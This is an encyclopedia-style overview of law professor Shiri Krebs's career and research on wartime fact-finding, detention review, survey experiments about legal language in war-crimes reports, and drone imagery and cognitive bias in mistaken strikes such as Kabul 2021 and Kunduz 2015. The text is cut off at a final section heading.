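# Shiri Krebs: career and research on fact-finding, targeting and technology in war

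## Career: from Jerusalem and Stanford to Deakin Law School

Shiri Krebs is a professor of law at Deakin University in Melbourne, Australia. She studies how courts, investigators and soldiers decide what is true in war, and how technology, especially drone video and prediction software, affects those decisions. Krebs examines how people come to accept one version of events, whereas much legal writing on war starts from an agreed version and asks whether the events were lawful. According to a biography from her doctoral years by the Munk School at the University of Toronto, her research questions included how lawyers come to treat some facts as "true" and how legal language affects people's beliefs about contested events. Her methods include interviews, the systematic coding of documents, and survey experiments in which different groups of respondents read different versions of the same story.

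### The rules on attacks

Most of this research concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armed forces fight once a war has begun. Military lawyers often call it the law of armed conflict. It binds both sides, whatever their reasons for fighting. Three of its rules govern attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, such as an ammunition store. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

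*Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism* (Krebs 2021) describes a case from Iraq to which the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply. On 3 May 2017 a satellite-guided bomb from an Australian Super Hornet hit a West Mosul house. Two civilians died, and two children survived with injuries. Both a drone and the jet itself had supplied images to the forces involved. Distinction allowed them to hit the house only if it was a military target, for instance because fighters were shooting from it. If it was, proportionality required them to weigh the likely harm to people inside or next door against the value of the strike. Precautions required them to find out, as far as they could, whether any such people were there.

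The Australian Defence Force acknowledged the deaths and injuries but identified no faulty action or process. IHL allows this finding because it judges attackers on what they could reasonably have believed at the time. An attacker who makes a reasonable mistake about who is in a house can kill a family without breaking any of the three rules. Much therefore depends on how soldiers form their beliefs and how well anyone checks them afterwards.

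### Jerusalem and Stanford

Krebs earned her first degree, in law and international relations, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem between 2001 and 2005. She completed a master's in international relations there in 2008, according to her Deakin University staff profile, *Shiri Krebs*. From 2005 to 2010 she was a legal adviser in the Chief Justice's chambers at the Israeli Supreme Court. Her field was international law, according to Stanford FSI's *International Law and Social Facts*, a notice for a talk she later gave with Mark Kelman. She also taught public international law at the Hebrew University in those years and won a dean's award for junior teachers in 2007.

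After leaving the court, she joined the Israel Democracy Institute, a research institute, to work on its "Terrorism and Democracy" projects, and wrote frequent opinion pieces for newspapers and blogs. Her publications on similar subjects in the following years include a 2011 article with M. Kremnitzer on illiberal legislation in Israel and a 2015 report, published in Jerusalem, on secrecy and oversight in targeted killing operations.

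In September 2010 she began graduate study at Stanford Law School. Deakin University gives 2012 as the date of her master's degree in its biographical text and June 2011 in its list of degrees, which fits the rest of the record better. Her master's thesis analysed cases of preventive detention, in which a state holds people for what they might do. It won Stanford's Steven M. Block Civil Liberties Award, which she lists under 2011.

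She was a teaching scholar at Santa Clara University in California in 2011–2012, where she taught courses on international humanitarian law and international criminal law. In 2012 she became a Law and International Security Fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). That fellowship is listed as ending in 2017 on an older Deakin University staff page, but in 2016 by the Humboldt Foundation, a German research funder that later supported her. She also held a Stanford fellowship for interdisciplinary graduate work from 2013 to 2016. She received her doctorate, on war crimes investigations and fact-finding during armed conflict, in 2017. She won two Stanford prizes for individual papers, one in dispute resolution (2012) and one in international law (2015), and has remained an affiliate scholar at CISAC.

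### Deakin and the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre

Krebs joined Deakin Law School as a senior lecturer in 2017 and became an associate professor in 2021 and a professor in 2023. Her early work there extended beyond war and included a study, published in 2019 with I. Nielsen and R. Smyth, of what gives the High Court of Australia its legitimacy. That year she also wrote short papers on drone imaging and military decisions for two Australian conferences where international lawyers don't usually present, one on computer ethics and the other on cyber warfare.

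Much of her research money at Deakin came from the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre (CSCRC). In Australia's cooperative research centres, companies, public agencies and universities pool money for applied research over a fixed term. The federal government announced this one in September 2017. *Govt to invest $50m in cybersecurity CRC* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reported that the government would contribute A$50 million over seven years and 25 partners would add A$89 million. The centre started work in 2018. CSCRC's *Who We Are* lists participants including Deakin and the University of New South Wales (UNSW), the Australian Federal Police, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence agency), Cisco, BAE Systems and National Australia Bank. Krebs's biographies call it the "Australian Government" CSCRC. That is a little misleading, since grants came from a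 company, Cyber Security Research Centre Limited, which the government and the other partners funded.

From 2021 to 2024 she co-led the centre's law and policy theme with Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney who directed the Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation. They were to help law and policy adapt to new cyber threats, and planned projects on the duties of individuals and organisations under the national cyber security strategy, on law and the circulation of information, and on responsible conduct in research. The grant list in Deakin University's *Shiri Krebs* gives an idea of the scale of the work.

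| CSCRC project | Dates | Sum (A$) | People named with Krebs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of Data in Australia | April–July 2020 | 10,000 | none |
| Cyber Security Law and Policy | July 2021–December 2024 | 495,000 | none |
| Data Sharing: Clarity in Contracting | August 2021–March 2022 | 2,000 | none |
| Responsible Research and Innovation in Collaborative Cyber Security Projects | March–September 2022 | 42,600 | Jayson Lamchek |
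| Grey Zones in Cyber Warfare | April 2023–March 2024 | 20,000 | Shiran Shahaf |
| Socrates (software security) | January–December 2024 | 120,978 | a Deakin team of about twenty |

The projects on data ownership, data sharing, responsible research and grey zones were small, totalling A$74,600. The data-ownership project began before Krebs became co-lead and produced a report to the CSCRC, which she wrote with Dakshina Chandra. The grey-zones project was the closest to her work on war. The term usually covers hostile acts that fall short of open armed conflict, such as an intrusion into another state's power grid, so lawyers disagree on whether IHL applies to them.

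Deakin University announced that Krebs had won the A$495,000 grant to fund a three-year postdoctoral post and its research costs, with the new researcher working alongside her. In *Hub secures $495,000 grant which will help enhance Cyber Security research*, Allens Hub used almost the same words but credited the sum to Bennett Moses, for a researcher based at UNSW. Neither university explained whether the CSCRC had made one grant or two. Two matching grants seem likelier, because Deakin's older staff page records income from the project of A$238,396 for 2022, A$41,250 for 2023 and A$82,500 for 2024. The total, about A$362,000, is well over half of A$495,000. An uneven split of a single grant would also fit those figures. Either way, the money was largely for another researcher's position and was not a personal research budget.

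Krebs also contributed to several submissions to government. While still a senior lecturer, she was one of at least eleven Deakin contributors to a submission on Australia's 2020 cyber security strategy. In it, Abdelrazek, Oo and colleagues recommended that every company, institution and level of government have a security strategy, and that the federal government provide toolkits and templates to help. Also in 2020, she led Deakin's response to the Data Availability and Transparency Bill, a draft law on sharing government data. She then wrote submissions with Bennett Moses and others on the national data strategy and the review of the Privacy Act (both 2021), and on a new framework for electronic surveillance (2022). In 2022, the Department of Home Affairs and the Attorney-General's Department consulted her in person on surveillance, and the National Data Commissioner did so on data sharing.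 In 2023, she joined a Deakin submission on safe and responsible AI.

The centre has closed. In January 2025 its chief executive, Rachael Falk, described being "surrounded by boxes and packing tape" in CSCRC's *Cyber Security Roadmap and Guidance for Cooperative Research Centres* (2025). The company was deregistered on 2 July 2025, according to Stoago's *What does Cyber Security Research Centre Ltd do for the Australian Government?*, and the federal government's list of *Current Cooperative Research Centres (CRCs)* no longer includes it. Several biographies of Krebs are out of date. CISAC's *Shiri Krebs*, for example, still lists her as co-lead of the CSCRC theme, a post that ended in 2024.

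### Fellowships and later posts

The same biography's description of her as chair of the Lieber Society on the Law of Armed Conflict is also out of date. The society is the American Society of International Law (ASIL) group for civilians and military personnel who study or practise IHL. It runs webinars and conference panels, and awards annual prizes for books and articles. Members elected Krebs to a three-year term in 2022. Her own profile has "until recently" in the text but "present" in the list of positions, while ASIL's *Lieber Society on the Law of Armed Conflict* now lists Loren M. Voss as chair. In 2023 and 2024, during Krebs's term, the society hosted a webinar series on international law and the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza.

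Her largest personal grant came from the Australian Research Council, the main public funder of university research outside medicine. The Australian Research Council (2022) approved A$446,593 for a three-year early-career fellowship on the regulation of predictive technologies in preventive counterterrorism, meaning measures that states take against people before any attack has happened. (The Humboldt Foundation gives the award as $465,000, but the funder's own figure is more reliable.) Krebs planned to collect United Nations Security Council resolutions that require states to gather, share and use such technologies, and to trace their effects on security and human rights in Australia and its security partners. Deakin University's *Deakin early career researchers receive prestigious DECRA grants* (2022) identifies the partners as the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada,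 New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The project's national interest statement, written before the work began, describes it as the first large-scale empirical study of its subject.

Sources also differ on the fellowship's dates. Deakin's grant list gives July 2023 to June 2026, while ARDC's *Regulating predictive technologies for preventive counterterrorism*, an entry in a national database of research grants, gives September 2023 to August 2026. Krebs says she started as a fellow on 1 September 2023, which supports the second set of dates. The scheduled term has ended by either set.

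On the same day in September 2023, she took up a Humboldt fellowship for experienced researchers at the University of Hamburg, hosted by Anne van Aaken of the university's Institute of Law and Economics. The fellowship lasted until 2025, and she combined it with a visiting position at Stanford, which the University of Giessen dates to 2023–2024. Hamburg also paid A$36,650 for a study of how drone images affect targeting and legal decisions, which ran from October 2024 to April 2025.

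In May 2024 Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) made Krebs a Visiting Legal Fellow. In this advisory role, international law academics give lectures and discuss new legal problems with the department's lawyers, according to DFAT's *Call for Expressions of Interest Visiting Legal Fellow Program*. She presented her findings on drone warfare and counterterrorism technologies at the department in June 2024. Her term covered 2024 and 2025, and two other professors hold the fellowships for 2026–2027, according to DFAT's *Visiting Legal Fellows 2026-2027*.

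Krebs is a professor at Deakin Law School and has held a leading post at its Centre for Law as Protection since March 2024. Her profile lists her as director, but Deakin University's *How our research enhances protection* describes the role as shared with Patrick Emerton, who works on constitutional theory and the morality of political violence. The centre studies how law can protect people from four kinds of threat: organised violence and abuse of government power, harmful technology, corporate abuse, and inequality. She and Emerton also lead the research on organised violence.

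The American Society of International Law gave Krebs its David D. Caron research prize in 2021. In 2022 she won Researcher of the Year at the Lawyers Weekly Women in Law Awards, and her work on drone images won a Deakin award for mid-career researchers.

### Briefings to armed forces and the United Nations

Krebs has also taken her research to the institutions she studies. Deakin University's *Shiri Krebs* lists training sessions between 2022 and 2024 for senior officers at the US Defense Department's institute of international legal studies in Rhode Island, and others at the Australian military's law training centre in Sydney. In May 2024 she gave a keynote at the German armed forces' Leadership Academy in Hamburg and taught small groups there. At the United Nations, she briefed the Secretary-General's high-level advisory board on international fact-finding in 2022 and sent it a written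 submission on bodies that could establish facts before a conflict breaks out. In 2023 she briefed the staff of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee. Freie Universität Berlin's *Professor Shiri Krebs* also lists briefings for members of the Security Council and the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights.

Krebs writes on her Deakin profile that her projects "have influenced decision-making processes" through these invitations, and other institutions' biographies repeat her phrase with small changes. The invitations are fair evidence that officers and officials wanted to hear the research, but weak evidence that they then did anything differently. None of the biographies mentions a manual, a targeting procedure or a UN mandate that changed after a briefing. The training sessions in Rhode Island and Sydney ran over three years, which suggests that the hosts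 found them useful enough to continue.

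## Court records and survey experiments on wartime fact-finding

In *Just Facts* (2017), her Stanford doctoral thesis, Krebs asked how legal rules affect the search for facts during armed conflict. Its three articles cover security detention hearings, decisions about targeted killing, and public reports of alleged war crimes. She combined interviews with document coding to study detention and targeted killing, and used survey experiments to study the public reports.

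Jenny Martinez, a scholar of international law, was Krebs's main adviser. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Robert MacCoun, Lee Ross and Michael Tomz. Ross, a social psychologist, co-wrote a well-known 1979 study in which people on opposite sides of the death penalty debate read the same evidence and moved further apart in their views. Krebs's experiments apply that idea to reports about soldiers.

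### Secret evidence in Israel's Supreme Court

Krebs's research on detention began with the Israeli Supreme Court, where she had worked as a legal adviser for about half of the period she studied. Administrative detention is preventive detention without charge. If a judge reviewing a case frees a dangerous person, an attack may expose the mistake, but no later event can reveal that a person kept in detention was harmless.

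Many legal scholars admired how the Israeli Supreme Court handled secret evidence in detention cases. After both sides have argued, the detainee and the defence lawyer leave the room. The judges then examine secret intelligence and question the security agency's officers, usually for about twenty minutes, and have to do the absent lawyer's job as well as their own. In *Agbar v. IDF Commander in Judaea and Samaria* (2007), the judges wrote that a court in this position should regard itself as a "temporary defence counsel", and denied the petition.

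Daphne Barak-Erez and Matthew Waxman, who were among the scholars who thought well of the system, called in 2009 for thorough research on the court's decisions. Krebs (2012) responded in *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy*, coding all 322 decisions on administrative detention from January 2000 to December 2010, including unpublished ones of a line or two. The court ordered no releases in these decisions and never openly rejected the secret evidence. Krebs left out an April 2000 ruling that Israel could not hold Lebanese detainees as bargaining chips. Some of them were freed as a result, but the case concerned the state's legal powers, not whether any particular detainee was dangerous.

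Most of the cases (282) concerned military detention orders. Detainees withdrew 102 of these petitions before the hearing and 53 after it. The court dismissed 125 and granted two. The state had filed one of the two to reverse a military court's release order. In the other, the court struck down rules that let officers hold people for 12 or 18 days without a judge's involvement, but it gave the state six months to replace them and released none of the petitioners.

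Across all types of detention, the state presented secret evidence behind closed doors in 95% of the 220 cases that reached a hearing. The judges explained little in their judgments. In 89 of the 127 military-order cases that ended in a judgment, it was one to six lines long. In two thirds of the military-order cases that reached a hearing, the judges did not mention how long the person had already been detained.

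Krebs interviewed 17 people to help explain these figures: five retired justices, four state attorneys, four defence lawyers, two representatives of the Israel Security Agency and two former detainees. One justice saw no way to dispute the agency's account without a defence lawyer there to object that "it never happened". A state attorney described the "intimacy" that closed hearings created between the judges and the state's side. Four of the five justices wanted special advocates, which Britain and Canada use. These are state-approved lawyers who represent a detainee's interests when judges look at secret material. Some defence lawyers objected that special advocates would only make the process look better.

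The state settled some of its weak cases before the judges ruled on them, so a decade without a release doesn't prove that the court wrongly kept anyone in detention. A petition prompted the agency to review the detention, and the lawyers then bargained, often over whether the state would renew the order when it expired. This helps explain why petitions rose for most of the decade even as the number of detainees fell. The court also brokered agreements itself in 17 military-order cases and made specific recommendations in 23 more.

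Krebs recognises this influence but doubts its value. Defence lawyers had to bargain without knowing how strong the evidence was, and agency officials told her that many settlements matched what they had intended to do anyway. For these claims she relies on a handful of interviews, some with people other participants had recommended. Her count of the outcomes is much more reliable because it covers every decision.

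JURIST's *In Israel, Atypical Detention and Typical Judicial Review* (2016), a commentary by a human rights lawyer who had clerked at the court, describes the same pattern. The court refused to cancel the detention of Al-Qeeq, a hunger striker, and instead "suspended" it while he was too ill to pose a threat. Krebs returned to the subject in *The Secret Keepers* (2023), after Khader Adnan died in an Israeli prison at the end of an 87-day hunger strike.

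### The legalization of truth and the Kunduz investigations

The judges in these hearings had the power to decide but had poor means of testing the facts. Fact-finding missions, which the UN or another organisation sends to establish what happened in a conflict, have a different problem because they usually can't compel anyone to accept the findings they publish.

For *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding* (2017), Krebs listed the 66 missions that the UN set up between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them in the last decade of that period. About 95% had instructions to investigate violations of international law, but only three had instructions to promote reconciliation, and only one mandate referred to establishing the truth. She calls this trend the "legalization of truth", meaning the use of legal language and categories to establish and present facts outside a courtroom.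 Its three elements are a verdict on whether someone broke the law, terms such as "war crimes", and the choice of law over other standards of judgment, such as morality.

Because fact-finding missions can't enforce their findings, they depend on persuasion. Krebs doubts two assumptions that their supporters make. The first, which she calls the credibility assumption, is that people will believe a careful legal report. The second, which she calls the mobilization assumption, is that people who learn of crimes by their own soldiers will want the offenders punished.

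Her main example is Kunduz, Afghanistan, where a US gunship fired on a hospital belonging to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) on 3 October 2015. The attack killed 42 people, most of them patients and staff. MSF, NATO, the UN mission in Afghanistan and the US military's Central Command each investigated. MSF and the UN mission concluded that the attack began at 2:07 a.m. and lasted about an hour, ending at 3:00 or 3:15. Central Command concluded that it lasted 30 minutes, ending at 2:38. The UN mission thought the attack might be a war crime. Central Command blamed human and equipment errors, found no war crime, and reported disciplinary or administrative measures against 16 people. Seven months after the attack, with four reports completed, MSF was still asking for an independent investigation.

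In an interview for CISAC's *Reports on war crimes should use language that reflects a moral, not legal, orientation*, Krebs argued that legal language had drawn attention away from the victims and the organisational failures behind the attack and towards a debate among lawyers. A simpler explanation for the conflicting facts is that investigators who can't see the same evidence will probably disagree about the length of an attack, whatever vocabulary they use. The US military had refused to give the UN mission information it needed, according to the 2016 working paper version of Krebs's article. The UN mission adopted MSF's findings, and NATO's conclusions matched Central Command's almost word for word, so the four reports amounted to two accounts.

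### The two survey experiments

Krebs could not repeat the Kunduz incident with a differently worded report, so she invented an incident and varied the wording of the report on it. The polling company YouGov ran two online experiments for her, with 1,000 Americans in December 2013 and 2,000 in April 2014, and matched both samples to the national population. The working paper gives the same samples, dates and hypotheses as the published article.

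All respondents read the same basic story. A bomb kills a US Marine in Afghanistan. Three Marines chase the attacker into a marketplace and shoot until they kill him, but their gunfire also kills four bystanders. The Marines say they saw weapons. Investigators conclude that the bystanders were unarmed civilians.

In the 2014 experiment, respondents then read one of three verdicts: the Marines had not violated international law, had violated it, or had committed war crimes. The report came from the UN, a US military court or a US federal court, making nine versions in all. Respondents rated the report's accuracy, objectivity and fairness on six-point scales, which Krebs converted to 0–100 scales. The three ratings rose and fell together, so she presented only the fairness results.

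Respondents in the 2013 experiment read a report from a team of international experts. One group read only the facts. The other four groups also read a verdict that the Marines had or had not violated international law, or that they had or had not violated "universal moral standards". The legal and moral versions were otherwise identical. Respondents rated the report and gave their views on whether the Marines had done the best they could, whether they should face prosecution, and whether the US government should compensate the victims.

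The table gives the main results. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. Cohen's d compares the difference with the usual spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference (100-point scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming or clearing the Marines, all respondents (2014) | Fairness of report | No clear difference | 0.3 |
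| The same, by political ideology (2014) | Fairness of report | Blaming reports lose 14.6 points relative to clearing ones with each step towards the conservative end | below 0.001 |
| "War crimes" or "violated international law" (2014) | Fairness of report | About 5% lower for "war crimes" (d = 0.15) | below 0.01 |
| Legal verdict, blaming or clearing (2013) | Support for prosecution | About 1 point | above 0.7 |
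| Legal verdict, blaming or clearing (2013) | Condemnation of the Marines | About 2 points | above 0.5 |
| Moral or legal blame (2013) | Support for prosecution | 9.1 points higher for moral blame (d = 0.29) | 0.003 |
| Moral or legal blame (2013) | Condemnation of the Marines | 7.3 points higher for moral blame | 0.01 |
| Moral or legal blame (2013) | Support for compensation | 8.6 points higher for moral blame | below 0.01 |

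Liberals thought the report fairer when it found that the Marines had broken the law, and conservatives when it cleared them. Moderates rated both versions about equally. Liberals rated the report 26 points higher than conservatives did when the UN blamed the Marines (d = 1.06), and 18 points higher when a US military court did (d = 0.66). Krebs had expected people to accept an unwelcome verdict more readily from an institution they trusted, as when conservatives hear from a military court that Marines broke the law, but she found no significant effect of that kind.

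These results are strong evidence against the credibility assumption but weaker evidence against legal language in particular. Everyone in the 2014 experiment read a legal verdict, so it can't show whether liberals and conservatives would have agreed if the report had stopped at the facts. A respondent could also accept that four civilians had died and still think the verdict unfair, so judgments of fairness don't show whether people believed the facts. Krebs notes that people react similarly to news coverage and to evidence on the death penalty, which suggests that legal reports share a weakness with other sources of information.

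The term "war crimes" had a much smaller effect. The effect was significant among conservatives, borderline among moderates (p = 0.05) and not significant among liberals, but the differences between the three groups were too small to show that ideology mattered. Krebs argues that the term threatens a national identity that Americans of all political views share. She also acknowledges that respondents may have disliked the punishment it implies, or thought the incident was not grave enough to deserve it.

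She gives that last possibility too little weight. Some of the respondents who thought the label unfair may have been right, because the invented report held the Marines to a standard of reasonable care, whereas many legal definitions of war crimes require intent or at least recklessness.

**Moral and legal blame.** Respondents who read that the Marines had broken the law were no more willing to condemn or prosecute them than those who read that the Marines had obeyed it. The sample was large enough to rule out a big effect, but not one of about five points. Respondents were more willing to compensate the victims when the legal report cleared the Marines. Among those who read a legal report blaming the Marines, 56% thought it fair but only 26% favoured prosecution, so many who thought the report fair did not favour prosecution.

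Moral blame drew more support for prosecution than legal blame among liberals, moderates and conservatives alike. In *'The Facts Speak for Themselves'*, a description of her project from 2013–14, Krebs had suggested that legal norms might put psychological distance between the facts and their audience. The result fits that idea but doesn't test it directly. Both reports blamed the Marines, so comparing them doesn't alone show whether the moral wording raised support for prosecution or the legal wording lowered it.

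Krebs acknowledges limits to both experiments. Respondents read a short text and answered at once, while the public usually learns about a real case through the media. Their answers don't show how they would vote or whether any government would act differently. She chose a small incident, partly because people might hide their real views about a massacre, so reactions to graver crimes could differ.

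### Evidence from outside the United States

In January 2017 Krebs tested the "war crime" label on a representative sample of 2,000 Jewish Israelis. She reported in *All's fair in the law of war?* (2019) that the label significantly reduced their willingness to believe information about Palestinian casualties and did not increase their empathy for the victims. Respondents were more likely to feel anger and resentment than guilt or shame. The finding on belief is more directly relevant to the credibility assumption than the American result is, because it concerns whether people believe the casualties occurred.

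In *Law Wars* (2020), Krebs connects this research to the death of Razan Al-Najjar, a Palestinian paramedic killed by Israeli fire near the Gaza border in June 2018. The Israeli military and human rights organisations disagreed about whether soldiers had aimed at her and who had been standing nearby. The experiment took place more than a year before she died, so it can't show that legal language caused that dispute.

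Other research is more favourable to international law. Wallace's *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?* used surveys from several countries with recent or continuing conflicts and found that people with more exposure to IHL were significantly less supportive of wartime abuses. This is a correlation, and people who learn about IHL may already have held different views. The result is compatible with Krebs's findings, because someone can oppose attacks on civilians in general and still reject a report that accuses their own army of one.

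Krebs discusses an earlier study by Jacob Ausderan. Survey data in the study suggested that people thought worse of their government's conduct after international criticism, but Ausderan's own experiment found no significant effect.

### Proposals for redesigning missions

Krebs wants organisations to decide on and rank a fact-finding mission's goals before they choose its form. In 2013 the UN Human Rights Council asked for a report on the human rights situation in the Central African Republic without saying why it wanted one. The investigators produced a legal analysis, apparently by default. A later mandate for Burundi included preventing further abuses, helping reconciliation and identifying perpetrators. These goals can conflict, since powerful leaders sometimes stop fighting only in return for an amnesty.

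If the goal is punishment, she recommends a court-like body with enforcement powers. For reconciliation, she points to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which considered personal stories and public debate as well as forensic evidence. To prevent a repeat, she favours the kind of blame-free inquiry that some experts recommend in medicine and aviation, because people hide their errors when they fear prosecution. She recommends this approach for Kunduz, where she thinks MSF mainly wanted to know how US forces came to attack a hospital. *Designing International Fact-Finding* (2018) continues her work on the design of missions and also deals with national identity.

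Her experiments only partly support these proposals. Neither experiment included a blame-free inquiry, a truth commission or a victim's story. She tested one alternative, moral blame, which made people more willing to prosecute, whereas a blame-free inquiry works by removing the threat of prosecution. Her principle of matching the form to the goal allows both, but the survey results support only the use of moral blame.

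Courts may not persuade people either. Krebs cites Marko Milanovic's analysis of opinion polls in the former Yugoslavia, where each ethnic group kept to its own version of the war despite an international tribunal's binding judgments. So fact-finding missions' lack of power can't fully explain why the public disbelieves them.

Legal reports also have uses besides persuading the offenders' compatriots. Prosecutors can use a record that sets out the evidence for each element of a crime. Survivors may want an official finding that someone wronged them, or grounds for claiming compensation. In her experiments, Krebs asked Americans about harm to Afghans and Jewish Israelis about harm to Palestinians. She did not measure the reactions of Afghans or Palestinians, who might lose trust in a fact-finding mission that gave up legal findings to win over Americans or Israelis.

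## Four mistaken strikes and the drone images behind them

In her survey experiments, Krebs studied people who read about an attack afterwards. She has also studied how the people who decide whether to attack use aerial visuals, meaning images and live video from drones and other aircraft. An early version of this work won her the Caron Prize under a different title, *The Effects of Visual Evidence on the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, according to *Drone visual, labels and cognitive bias in targeting operations*, an episode of the Law and the Future of War podcast with Krebs. She then wrote a short version, *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, for the military law blog Articles of War in February 2022.

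In the full article, *Above the law*, Krebs (2023) argues that aerial visuals give armed forces essential information but have limits that the people relying on them often can't see. She wants soldiers to use the images better, and does not claim that they would decide better without them.

### Three kinds of problem

Some of the problems are technical. A camera covers a limited area for a limited time. Infrared sensors find people at night by their heat but don't show colour, so a crew can't see the red of a red cross. Many feeds have no sound, and equipment fails. Viewers may never ask what is missing from the screen.

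Other problems are cognitive and can distort the reading of any evidence. Krebs discusses four biases in particular:

- Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes.
- Availability bias is the tendency to overrate the chance of something that comes easily to mind, such as a repeat of last week's attack.
- Representativeness bias is the tendency to judge by resemblance and neglect probability. Someone who looks like the insurgent in a training exercise becomes an insurgent, however few insurgents there are in the area.
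- Anchoring bias is the tendency to adjust a first estimate too little when new evidence arrives.

Krebs thinks armed forces have learned to expect such biases in human judgment but treat images as an objective remedy. She thinks these biases still affect how people interpret the images.

She calls the remaining problems human-technical, because they arise when people and machines work together. Salience means that moving pictures draw attention away from text and speech. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Crews who depend on a sensor may also lose skill and judge badly when it fails. The hardest of her claims to test is one she takes from critical theorists such as Donna Haraway and Derek Gregory. Krebs argues that the view from above objectifies people, because it removes the details that make them individuals and leaves shapes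 to sort into categories such as "fighter" and "civilian".

### Borrowed experiments on video feeds

Krebs relies on other researchers' experiments in this article, most of all one that John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods published in 2009, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*. Eight incident commanders, the officials who direct emergency responses, managed a simulated disaster using spoken messages, text and a video feed that imitated a drone's. Nearly all of them missed important changes that the messages and text reported but the video didn't show. They searched less widely and did little cross-checking. The researchers had presented work on the same question a year earlier, in *Seeing is believing* (McGuirl, Sarter and Woods 2008).

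This is good evidence that experienced people can neglect what isn't on the screen. But eight participants are too few to show how often this happens, and none of them was choosing a target.

In a 2017 field experiment by Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet, some participants on a patrol received video from an unmanned ground vehicle a few dozen metres ahead. They were slower to get their bearings and respond to threats than participants without it, and reported a heavier workload. Laura Marusich and colleagues found in 2016 that extra information, even when accurate and relevant, did not always improve decisions.

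Krebs cites a 1999 experiment on automation bias by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with an automated monitoring aid made more errors, both by failing to act and by acting wrongly. The experiment is less relevant to drone video because a camera feed makes no recommendations, unlike a monitoring aid, which alerts its user when something needs attention.

### The Kabul car strike

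On 26 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a bombing at Kabul airport killed many people. US forces then received intelligence that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would attack the airport again using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. On 29 August drone operators saw a white Corolla drive to a compound they associated with ISIS-K. They followed the car for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer who worked for an aid organisation.

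Krebs reconstructs the analysts' reasoning from the military investigation:

| What the analysts saw | How they interpreted it |
|---|---|
| The car stopped around the city, and men got in and out | Members of an ISIS-K cell were meeting |
| The route looked "erratic" | The driver was avoiding security cameras before an attack |
| Men carefully loaded heavy containers | The containers held explosives (they held water) |
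| A motorcycle was nearby | It was the second vehicle in the intelligence |
| A gate closed behind the car and someone approached it | An accomplice was waiting at a staging point |

The analysts interpreted each of the five seemingly separate signs of an attack by assuming that this was the car in the intelligence, so together the signs added little to the original suspicion. An aid worker doing errands could have produced all of them.

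Trees and an overhanging roof hid part of the courtyard where Ahmadi parked. One analyst noticed movement from the house too late to react. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

After commanders had approved the strike, a report arrived that the attackers would wait until the next day. The team went ahead because it did not want to lose sight of the car. Krebs sees this as an effect of salience. Another explanation is that the report did not suggest they had the wrong car, and people convinced that a car holds a bomb have a reason to destroy it while they can see it. Still, a day's delay would have given the team time to find out who the driver was.

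The US military first called the attack a "righteous strike". After *The New York Times* challenged this account, an Air Force review concluded that the strike was a mistake caused by "execution errors" and confirmation bias, and that it broke no law. Krebs adds that anchoring, availability and representativeness biases may also have contributed. The file doesn't show which of these biases were involved, since any of them could have produced the same chain of interpretations.

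She also finds no sign that anyone tried to check the licence plate or identify the driver. But US Central Command released only 66 pages of its investigation, partly redacted, after the newspaper sued, so any such attempt may not appear in them.

### Firewood in Gaza and a gate in Kunduz

On 4 January 2009, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza, soldiers ordered about 100 members of the Al-Samouni family to gather in one house. The next morning, five of the men went outside to collect firewood. Officers in a war room mistook the wood in grainy drone images for rocket-propelled grenades. The attack killed two of the men at the door and then 19 people in the house.

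Ground troops had sent the family to the house, so the Israeli military already had information that could have corrected the mistake. Krebs argues that the urgent image drew attention away from that information. This case is a better example of salience than the Kabul report, because the neglected information concerned who was in the house. But the Israeli investigators did not say whether anyone in the war room had considered it.

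A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded in 2009 that the attack was a deliberate strike on civilians. In April 2011, before the Israeli investigation had finished, Goldstone wrote in *The Washington Post* that the attack was "apparently" the result of a commander misreading a drone image. Israeli authorities used the op-ed to dismiss the whole report as false, including facts about the attack that their own military had not disputed. Military prosecutors closed the case in 2012. If the commander misread the image, that would counter the charge of intending to kill civilians, but the commander may still have been wrong not to ask the troops on the ground first.

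Investigators published conflicting reports on the Kunduz hospital attack. The gunship's crew believed they were under threat and flew a wider circle than planned, which made their targeting system less precise. The sensors pointed to an empty field, so the crew searched nearby for a "large building" and found the hospital about 300 metres away. The navigator questioned the match, and the sensor operator went back to the original coordinates and found the correct building. The crew asked for a better description and were told to look for an arch-shaped gate. They saw a covered gateway at the hospital and decided that the hospital was the target.

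Krebs suggests that confirmation bias led the crew to accept the hospital and stop looking for a better match. But by her own account, they had already seen and rejected the correct building. The vague description seems at least as important as any bias. The hospital was flying a Médecins Sans Frontières flag, but infrared sensors could not show it. The aircraft's list of protected sites had not fully loaded, so the system could not warn the crew.

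Kunduz is also an odd example of heavy reliance on images, because the aircraft could not transmit video and the crew's view was poor. Krebs argues that dependence on sensors had eroded the crew's skill, but she has no measure of how well they, or a less dependent crew, would have managed without sensors. Her evidence for objectification is similarly weak. It includes a commander's impression from aerial surveillance that the area was "swarming with insurgents", but soldiers might use such language whatever their source of information.

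### The Bakr boys and the law

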